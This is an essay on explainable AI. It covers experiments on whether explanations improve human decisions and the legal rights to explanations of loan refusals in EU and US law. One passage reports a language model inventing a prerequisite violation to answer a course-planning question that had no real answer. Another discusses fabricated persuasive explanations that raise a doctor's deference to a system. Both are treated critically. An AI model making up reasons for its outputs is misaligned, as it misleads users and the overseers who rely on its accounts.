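In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that researchers should first name the decision an explanation is meant to support, then judge the explanation by how much it improves that decision. For example, a loan officer has to decide which of a model's refusals to overrule, and a doctor using a diagnostic system has to decide whom to treat. They treat faithfulness and the ability to predict a model as proxies for this goal, since an explanation can be faithful and help people predict the model without changing any decision. In a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman adds that anyone who proposes a new method should also say how they expect people to use its explanations.

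The rejected applicant also has to decide whether to look for extra work, ask for a smaller loan, try another bank or give up. The bank's explanation should depend on which of these are realistic. "We would have lent you this amount if you earned $3,000 a month" is useful to someone who can take on more shifts. Someone on a fixed income can't act on it, and would gain more from learning that the bank would have approved a slightly smaller loan.

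### Putting a value on an explanation

Guo and colleagues describe a decision by the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a payoff for each combination of action and state. In their medical example, a doctor chooses whether to order a biopsy for a patient who may have a disease. The payoff is 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for a needless biopsy, and something in between, such as 0.5, for no biopsy. An explanation is a piece of information that may change the choice, so

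value of an explanation = expected payoff of the best decision with it − expected payoff of the best decision without it

Most explanation software computes its explanation from the patient's data and the model's output. A perfect reasoner who already had both would learn nothing new from the explanation, so its value under this formula would always be zero for that reasoner. Anyone who offers such an explanation is therefore assuming that people don't get all the information they could from the data, which is surely true when they read a chest X-ray.

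Guo and colleagues calculate how much the perfect reasoner would gain from seeing the details of each case instead of treating every case alike, and how much of that gain people already achieve with their own judgements. If little is left, an explanation is unlikely to help. If a lot is left, researchers can test the explanation by giving it to a random half of the participants in an experiment and comparing the two groups' average payoffs.

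Suppose a system gives yes-or-no diagnoses and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Overruling a wrong answer then always produces the right one, so

correct diagnoses = 80 + wrong answers the doctor overrules − right answers the doctor overrules

A doctor who always follows the system gets 80 right. If an explanation exposes 10 of the 20 errors but also makes the doctor reject 5 correct answers, the total rises to 85. If it exposes only 4 errors and makes the doctor reject 9 correct answers, the total falls to 75.

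An explanation can also do harm by being too convincing. A doctor who sees only the system's answers, and is suspicious of them, might get 85 cases right by overruling 10 errors and 5 correct answers. A persuasive explanation might reduce those numbers to 3 and 1. The doctor would then reject 4 fewer correct answers but accept 7 more errors, and would get only 82 cases right.

Guo and colleagues use payoffs because counting correct diagnoses treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the 10 errors the explanation exposed were all false alarms, and the 5 correct answers it led the doctor to reject were all real cases of the disease. If missing a disease is three times as bad as a needless biopsy, the explanation prevents 10 units of harm and causes 15, so it makes the decisions worse even though accuracy rises from 80% to 85%.

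Many researchers aim instead for appropriate reliance, which usually means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this definition makes people responsible for luck. If two identical loan applications get the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the advice would be appropriate in only one case. They prefer to call reliance appropriate if people defer to the system whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. This fits the formula above, which also judges decisions by what people could expect when making them.

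### What the experiments found

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in these studies the system alone did better than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the system 87%, and people with the system 75%. Explanations could have produced such an improvement just by persuading people to follow a system that was more accurate than they were.

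Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the system did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the system's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short argument. About 100 people completed each version. On the review tasks, the largest bonuses went to people who did better than the system, so participants could not earn them by blindly agreeing with it.

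On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. This rose to 89% when they saw the system's answer and confidence, and was 88% when they also saw highlighted words. On all three tasks, explanations gave no significant gain over showing confidence. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations improved people's accuracy when the system was right and reduced it when the system was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy when the system was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes anyway.

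Guo and colleagues reanalysed the review data and found that most of the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own judgements already contained. A pilot study without explanations could have predicted the disappointing result. They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which highlighting the words that influenced the system raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. But much of that gain probably had little to do with which words were highlighted, because highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points.

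*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of such experiments. It combines 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. It compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). Adding an explanation to the advice made no significant difference.

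Whether the person or the AI was better to begin with mattered much more. Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classified images of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so people probably make the results worse in more cases now.

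Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reading of the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They point out that participants rarely found out whether their decisions had been right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included versions with such feedback. When people got explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination seemed to do better than either alone (g = 0.30).

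The second figure is based on only 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no real gain. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways. If Berger and colleagues are right, lending is an unfavourable case, because a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

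Results from medicine look better, with most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reporting benefits from combining people and AI. But a doctor with AI can do better than a doctor alone and still do worse than the AI. The studies also mostly measured performance on short-term tasks rather than patient outcomes.

### What readers need to know already

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng et al., 2022) offers a mathematical reason for the mixed results. It distinguishes between understanding what the model does, knowing the right answer and recognising the model's errors. Most methods derive explanations from the model alone, and the model's prediction is already its best guess. The paper proves that once people have seen the prediction, they can't learn anything more from such an explanation about the right answer or whether the model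 is wrong, unless they bring some knowledge of the task themselves.

They illustrate this with an alien who has to sort articles by topic but understands no human language. A model classifies an article as sport, and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but can't tell whether the model is right to do so. A human reader knows what basketball is and can judge whether the word is relevant and whether it points to the right topic.

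Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, who guessed from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone saw a prediction and which of the two features had supposedly mattered more. Some participants saw the features labelled only as "feature A" and "feature B", so they couldn't use what they knew about incomes. They agreed with the prediction 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the others. People who expected education to matter more than age agreed 91% of the time when the explanation fitted their expectations and 84% when it didn't, although the predictions were the same.

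The experiment shows that people compare explanations with what they already believe. This helps if their beliefs are sound, but an explanation that matches a prejudice will also seem right. The experiment measured agreement with made-up predictions, so it does not directly test the proof or show that anyone made better decisions.

The proof applies only to explanations derived from the model alone, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about the model's errors. For example, a loan officer might read that the model refused an application because of low income, and that 30% of similar past refusals were wrong. The error rate is useful even to an officer who knows little about lending.

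### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld argue from the experiments that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets people verify the answer, and that how the system arrived at the answer matters much less. In their main example, a system determines whether there is a way through a maze. Someone who sees only "yes" has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the system also draws the path, they can check whether it crosses a wall.

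Checking the path takes much less work than finding it. An answer that there is no way through is harder to verify, because no single path can prove it. The explanation also has to suit the question. If a maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest, a path to the recommended exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, but the shortest paths to all three would.

Fok and Weld applied this idea to 29 published results. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people with AI did better than people or AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

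People can't verify a model's prediction for many of the decisions they most want help with. A loan officer, for example, can't check in advance whether an applicant will repay. Feature scores don't solve this, since a model can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one. The officer can still check some of the model's inputs, such as the applicant's income.

Guo and colleagues think that Fok and Weld go too far, because information can improve a decision without proving any particular answer. For example, it can show a doctor that the system is unreliable for a certain kind of patient. The doctor may then give more weight to something the system had no data on, such as how the patient looks. This objection seems right. Fok and Weld have identified an especially good way for an explanation to help, but probably not the only one.

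### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller, who had urged machines to explain as people do, later argued that decision support should often stop recommending answers. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to decide and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against that option and any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

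Miller calls the second approach evaluative AI. It draws on research showing that experts first use intuition to narrow the options and then look for evidence about each one. A recommendation interrupts this process by fixing their attention on a single answer. With evaluative AI, a loan officer could select "will repay" and see that low debts count in favour of it and a low income against it, then do the same for "will default", without the system recommending either.

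Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. They measured how strongly each feature of a house supported a price range with

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this price range) / P(feature | the other price ranges)]

A positive number is evidence for the price range, and a negative number is evidence against it. For example, if old houses are twice as common in the low range as in the others, being old counts as log 2 in favour of a low price. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges. The Brier score in the table measures how far people's stated confidence was from the truth, so lower is better.

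| What people saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, recommendation hidden | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on every price range | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on every price range had the best Brier scores and took no longer than the others. But the researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people less likely to agree with it. If the percentages in the table held for a model that was right in 80 of 100 cases, people would get at most about 71 answers right with the recommendation and 70 with the full evidence, so both groups would do better to follow the model every time. People might trust a more accurate model more, so this calculation shows only that the result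 may not hold for such a model.

The evidence also comes from the same fallible model. For one expensive house, the evidence clearly favored a medium price, and every participant in a follow-up study chose medium.

In a later experiment by Benk and Miller (2026), reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people decided whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI support was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were about as accurate overall as those who got one, but took 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9.

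The two groups differed in how much evidence they required before saying yes. Benk and Miller measured this with

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is how often people say yes when the theme is present, and the false alarm rate is how often they say yes when it isn't. Z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A higher c means people want more evidence before they say yes. Recommendations lowered c, while people who saw only evidence had a c close to that of people with no AI support. Knowing more about the task did not protect people from this shift.

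Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias because it does not show up in accuracy figures. In a criminal investigation, requiring less evidence could mean more false accusations. But in this experiment, people without AI support were already very reluctant to say yes, so recommendations moved them closer to the neutral point. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which Guo and colleagues want researchers to determine first.

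Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, made by someone who is accountable for them and has time to think. That could suit a loan officer reviewing a few large business loans, but not one who deals with hundreds of small applications a day. It would suit emergencies even less. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a test of decision support for urgent medical events, participants answered before the system's correct recommendation appeared in 103 of 306 cases.

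### Testing instead of explaining

If explanations rarely improve decisions, they may matter less than evidence that the system works. London (2019) makes this argument for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors rightly prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because experience showed that it worked. London argues that where people understand causes poorly, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and verifying its accuracy. Amann and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, report similar arguments, along with evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

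The experiments give this position considerable support. Bansal and colleagues found that a simple confidence figure was as useful as an explanation, and such a figure is useful only if someone has tested it. People can also use test results to decide when to defer to a system. A doctor who is right in 70% of cases of some kind has good reason to follow a system that is right in 95% of them, even if it gives no explanation.

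But a test covers only the conditions in which it is run. The image model that had learned to rely on the hospital's name on cancer scans could have passed any test that used scans from the same hospitals. The explanation revealed a fault that would have appeared only when the model was used at other hospitals. Tests of a lending model have a similar gap, because the bank has no repayment records for people it refused.

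Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that the benefits of a system depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output, so a less accurate system that they understand may do more good than a more accurate one that they don't. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. The first argument is plausible where doctors would otherwise ignore or misuse a system. The second paper's claim about accuracy may hold for particular systems, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no such effect on average.

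Explanations can also reveal that someone has defined the decision too narrowly. A commenter on Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that the system rejected an applicant because being trans made their job less secure. The officer might approve the loan for that reason. If the payoff counts only repayments, the explanation may have made the decision worse, but many people would think the officer was right. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanation should cover cases where the stated decision problem is wrong.

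London's argument is therefore strongest where the goal is clear, outcomes are known and the system will be used on the same kinds of cases it was tested on. In lending, outcomes are often unknown, the goal may be unclear and new cases may differ from those tested, so a bank needs both tests and some way to see what its model relies on.

### Unfaithful explanations that improve decisions

If better decisions are all that matter, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to how the system reached its answer. Fok and Weld accept this for a single decision. They compare such an explanation to a careful argument that a person works out after finding an answer by intuition. Others can use the argument to check the answer. Similarly, a system might recognise solvable mazes by some obscure visual pattern while a separate program draws the path. Anyone could use the path to confirm that there is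 a way through, even though it wouldn't show how the system reached its answer.

Such an explanation seems acceptable as long as nobody presents it as an account of how the system works. Its reader relies on a claim about the maze, which they can check, rather than one about the model. The same path would mislead an engineer who used it to find out why the system fails on certain mazes.

An unfaithful explanation that improves decisions by persuasion is harder to defend. Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a doctor who distrusts it overrules 10 correct answers and one wrong one, leaving 86 correct decisions. Inventing a convincing medical reason for every answer could raise that number to 95. By the value formula, these would be excellent explanations. But if the system later became less accurate, the invented reasons would be just as convincing, and the doctor would have lost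 the habit of questioning it. The hospital could instead show the doctor the system's test results and the record of the doctor's own overrulings. This evidence might persuade the doctor more slowly, but it would be true, and the hospital could update it if the system got worse.

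## The view that an explanation should let people contest a decision

A loan officer can use an explanation to decide which refusals to overrule, but the applicant can only ask the bank to reconsider or submit a different application later. People who hold this view think a good explanation gives the applicant grounds for a challenge or a way to change the outcome, which it can do without describing what happens inside the model.

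An applicant may have different grounds for challenging a refusal. The bank may have used a wrong figure, like the clerk's $2,800 when the payslip showed $3,800. It may have considered something it has no right to consider, such as the applicant's sex. Or it may have used correct figures and lawful criteria without knowing that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. A letter meant to support a challenge might read, "We refused your application for a $20,000 loan because of your income of $2,800 a month. We would have lent you $20,000 on an income of $3,000, or $18,000 on your present income. We also considered your existing debts. If any of this is wrong, or we have missed something, one of our staff will review the decision with you."

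The main argument for the view is that being able to contest a decision gives some protection to people who have little power over it. An applicant has to live with a bank's refusal and had no say in how the bank built its model, whereas a doctor can ignore a system whose explanation is unconvincing. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have accepted versions of this argument, so for a bank, providing such an explanation is partly a legal duty.

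### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. When such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, Article 22(3) gives that person the right to have a human step in, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the regulation's preamble, and scholars argued for years about whether people had a right to one. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

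The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract worth €10 a month to a customer identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the firm had assessed her, it gave her a score and told her it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. But the Vienna city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already met its duty, so CK went to court again. By then there were also signs that the information was false. The score CK had received indicated very good credit, but in its actual assessment the firm had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

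The Vienna court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, the firm would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It considered the wording of Article 15(1)(h), its context and its purpose, which is mainly to let people use their rights under Article 22(3). Someone who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't contest it effectively. The Court concluded that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because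 the person could not make sense of either. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. It left that decision to the Vienna court, so the judgment permits counterfactual explanations but does not require them.

Because of the words "actually applied", a bank can't satisfy the law with a persuasive but inaccurate account of its model. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it described to CK, the firm must explain the difference. The view therefore requires some faithfulness. An applicant gains nothing by contesting a reason the model never used. But the applicant needs to know only what the bank used and how it affected the result, which is much less than a researcher studying the network would want to know. To check the $2,800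 figure, the applicant can use another part of Article 15, which gives people access to the data a company holds about them.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also found that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever it would expose a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

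The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, but a bank cannot always avoid it by having a clerk sign each refusal. In 2023 the Court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can be the automated decision if the company using it "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that a newer law on consumer credit applies more broadly, from 20 November 2026, wherever a credit assessment merely involves automated processing of personal data. Applicants can then ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, human intervention and a review of the decision.

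Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a similar right for listed high-risk uses of AI, including assessing creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right suits cases where a person makes the final decision, because the applicant can ask how much the officer relied on the model.

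It is unclear when this right takes effect. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July. Obligations for high-risk systems of this kind now begin on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the delay as covering Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so one could argue that the right already applies. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems, so one could argue that it can't apply yet. The GDPR right applies in either case.

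### What US law requires

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has required US lenders to give reasons for much longer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to notify a consumer within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must state its specific reasons, including the principal ones, or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

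The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The bank could therefore send a letter with the single word "income". The applicant would not learn about the $3,000 threshold, and would have no figure to compare with the payslip to discover the clerk's mistake.

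The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average for people who only just passed, and the other the average for all applicants. Suppose the bank's scores looked like this:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
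|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 48 | 50 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 33 | 44 |
| Loan amount | 25 | 26 | 27 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall was on income (8 points) when compared with people who just passed, but on debts (14 points) when compared with all applicants. The bank may use either method, so it can choose which factor heads the list. With three factors it could list them all, but with hundreds, the choice of method could determine which four the applicant hears about. The loan amount comes last by both methods because $20,000 is an ordinary sum to ask for, even though the applicant would have got a loan by asking for less.

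In January 2024, the law firm Skadden noted in *CFPB applies adverse action notification requirement* that this part of the commentary had not changed materially in more than 20 years. The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how the duty applies to complex algorithms and on the proper use of its sample forms, but withdrew both in May 2025 through a notice in the Federal Register. In the notice, which also covered many other documents, the CFPB said that much of its guidance went beyond the law, but did not say this specifically of the two circulars. The regulation and its commentary still require lenders to give accurate and specific reasons, whatever kind of model they use.

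### Finding the nearest approval

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a 2018 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposed a method that suits this view well. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change to get a different one. Their method searches for the smallest change to the input that produces the desired output, which gives a counterfactual explanation such as the sentence about $3,000. The applicant can use this explanation without knowing anything about the model, and the bank discloses much less than it would by publishing the model.

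The search adjusts a copy of the application to make the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (model's score for the copy − score needed for approval)² + distance between the copy and the original

The first part penalises a copy that the model would not approve, and the second penalises a copy that differs a lot from the real application. If λ is small, the search stays close to the original and may not find a copy that the model would approve. The program therefore raises λ until the copy's score is close enough to the score it needs.

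The result depends on how the program measures distance, because it has to compare dollars of monthly income with dollars of loan. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that field typically varies, and add up the results:

distance = sum over all fields of (size of the change ÷ typical variation in that field)

They measure typical variation by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the median. Suppose this is $800 for monthly incomes at the bank and $10,000 for loan amounts. The table compares the two changes in the letter, first by this measure and then as a percentage.

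| Change that leads to approval | Distance by typical variation | Distance as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises from $2,800 to $3,000 | 200 ÷ 800 = 0.25 | 7.1% |
| Loan falls from $20,000 to $18,000 | 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.20 | 10% |

The smaller loan is the nearest approval by the first measure, and the higher income is the nearest by the second. Anyone with access to the model could rerun the application to confirm that both statements are true. Neither measure reflects how hard each change would be for the applicant, who could ask for a smaller loan tomorrow but might wait years for a raise.

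The bank therefore chooses which of the two answers to give the applicant. If it makes little money on smaller loans, it could mention only the income. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which would make it harder for the bank to report only the answer that suits it. A short scorecard of the kind Rudin recommends would help more, because the applicant could work out all the changes that lead to approval. But with a complicated model, somebody still has to choose which changes to report.

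### Advice that doesn't help, or hides something

A counterfactual can be correct but useless to the person who gets it. The most similar case that would be approved might be one in which the applicant is ten years younger or started their present job in 2015. Programmers can prevent such answers by limiting the fields that the search may change. Researchers use the term "recourse" for a change that a person could make to get a better outcome. When the aim is to find recourse, it makes sense to exclude age, sex and past events.

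But this restriction can hide the facts an applicant most needs to challenge a decision. The dishonest letter that Martens and colleagues describe mentions a woman's income, job tenure and loan, but not that the model would have approved a man. If the search isn't allowed to change the applicant's sex, it can produce a letter like this even if nobody means to deceive her. A bank that wants to support both recourse and challenges should therefore run at least two searches, one over what the applicant can change and another over what the bank is not allowed to consider.

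The second search would still miss indirect discrimination. A model that isn't given an applicant's race might use a postcode that is closely associated with it. This became harder to challenge under US law in July 2026. Regulation B had allowed claims that a neutral rule harmed a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm, but a new rule removed this "effects test", as National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains. The CFPB now reads the law as prohibiting a neutral criterion only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people. A letter that truthfully named the postcode would give the applicant no evidence of that intention.

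Banks also object that the sentence about $3,000 reveals their threshold, and some applicants might use it to decide how much to exaggerate their income. These worries seem manageable, because one letter reveals the threshold for only one combination of loan and debts, and the bank can ask for payslips to check income. In Europe, a bank with a serious trade-secret claim can take it to the authority or the court, but it can't simply refuse to explain.

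Recourse also takes time, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. An applicant who takes on extra shifts to reach $3,000 may find that the threshold has risen and be refused again, even though the original letter was true. If the bank wants people to act on its advice, it should state how long the offer stands and honour it for that period.

### True explanations of unjustified refusals

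The most serious objection is that an explanation can describe a model correctly without showing whether its decision was justified. Two banks could have models that give the same answer to every possible application. One bank set its $3,000 limit because people with lower incomes had often fallen behind on loans of this size. The other has the same limit because its records wrongly listed thousands of repaid loans as defaults. Both banks would send the applicant the same letter, and it would be true in both cases. The applicant has good grounds to complain about the second bank but can't tell from the letters which bank made the error.

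More careful counterfactuals would not solve this, because the method uses only the model and the application, and neither contains the outcomes that would show whether the limit makes sense. Feature scores calculated from the model's outputs alone have the same problem. Chen and colleagues' proof about explanations derived only from a model leads to a similar conclusion for people who use the model's advice.

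Several papers from 2026 make related criticisms, according to SmarterArticles. Three researchers in Germany argue that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular explanation methods cannot show people whether a decision about them was wrong. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber systematically reviewed research meant to connect explainable AI with the law and found that most of it fails to do so. The example of the two banks suggests that the first criticism is right about methods that use only the model.

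US law explicitly allows this gap. Under the commentary to Regulation B, lenders must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, but the letter doesn't have to justify the factor. To contest the limit itself, the applicant would need the kind of reason Swartout wanted programs to give, such as how often people with incomes just below $3,000 had failed to repay similar loans, compared with people just above it. The bank may have these figures for loans it made, but not for the people it refused.

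Defenders can reply that the explanation does not have to justify the decision, because it only starts a process. The Court of Justice tied the right to information to the right to contest, and the preamble of the GDPR lists an explanation alongside human intervention and the chance to respond. An applicant who spots the clerk's mistake, or who has a signed contract for a better-paid job, does not need statistics about repayment to win. The reply seems convincing for complaints like these.

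It works less well when the model's rule is at fault. The applicant can demand a review, but the reviewer needs evidence beyond the model's output and the letter. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation is likely to agree with it, as people usually did in Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, even when the recommendation was wrong. The right to contest may achieve little unless the bank does something like giving its reviewers the repayment records and the authority to reverse refusals.

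Another reply is that regulators can find what individual applicants can't. In its 2023 circular on reasons for refusals, since withdrawn, the CFPB argued that requiring lenders to explain their decisions helps prevent and identify discrimination. A pattern rarely shows in a single letter but can show across thousands of decisions. The Vienna expert's request for a year of scores would have allowed such comparisons. The Court did not give CK a general right to other people's data, but it required companies to show disputed information to an authority or a court. European data protection authorities can also demand all the information they need for their work. An authority could rerun a bank's past applications with only the applicant's sex changed and count how many refusals became approvals.

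This would expose the dishonest letter in Martens and colleagues' example far more reliably than better wording could. But an authority needs a reason to investigate that bank, and a complaint is an obvious one. The woman who received the letter believes she was refused because of her income, her job tenure and the size of her loan, so she is unlikely to complain.

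## The view that the right explanation depends on who is asking

A letter that helps an applicant contest a loan refusal is little use to an engineer who wants to improve the model, and an authority looking for discrimination has to compare thousands of decisions. People who hold this view conclude that no single explanation of the refusal is best for everyone. Even two applicants may need different letters. One knows that they earn $2,800 but thought that was enough, so the bank should tell them that it wanted $3,000 for a loan of this size. Another earns $3,800, so the bank should tell them that it has $2,800 on file. On this view, the bank should find out what people want to know and what they already believe before it explains anything.

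### The parts of a why-question

The philosophical case comes from Bas van Fraassen's 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. In its chapter *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, van Fraassen calls the term "explains" "radically context-dependent", which means that whether something explains a fact varies with the situation and the people in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* summarises the account he built on this idea. An explanation answers a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

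question = (P, X, R)

P is the topic, the fact someone wants explained. X is the contrast class, the set of alternatives that could have occurred (Miller's foil is one of these). R is the relevance relation, the kind of information that counts as an answer. For example, someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know why this one is warped and another isn't, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. They may want to know what caused the warping, or what purpose the shape serves in a power station. A good answer must be true, make P more probable compared with the alternatives, and do better than other available answers.

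Suppose the loan applicant is a woman who asked for $20,000, and last year's version of the model would have approved her. Three people ask why the model refused her.

| Who asks | Refused instead of what? | What counts as relevant | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Being approved | Something she could change | She earns $2,800, and the model would have approved this loan at $3,000 |
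| The bank's engineer | Being approved, as last year's model would have done | A difference in training | The new training data contain more defaults by people earning under $3,000 |
| A regulator | Being approved, like a man who also earns $2,800 | A lawful or unlawful ground | He asked for only $18,000, and changing her sex on the form makes no difference |

All three answers can be true at once, but the applicant can't change the training data, and the engineer already knows about the $3,000.

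Some why-questions should get no direct answer. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, set out van Fraassen's conditions for the question "why P rather than the alternatives?" to arise. What we know must imply that P is true and the alternatives are false, and it must not rule out every relevant answer. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) describes a language model that answered a question that failed the last condition. A user of course-planning software asked why Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 3. A solver searched for requirements that ruled out semester 3 and found none, because that plan would have been equally good. The user's question assumed there was a reason, and the language model still generated one, that the change would violate the prerequisites of other courses. A loan applicant who asks why the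 bank held a job change against them could likewise be given a reason even if the job change did not count against them.

### Limits on what counts as relevant

The philosophers Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that if people's interests determine what is relevant, it seems that anything could explain anything. In their example, someone who takes "relevant" to mean astral influence asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year. A true description of where the planets were that day would then seem to explain his death.

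Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen had already excluded such cases. Accepted science first determines which factors are relevant, and the questioner's interests only select among them. Astrology is not accepted science, so a scientist should reject the question.

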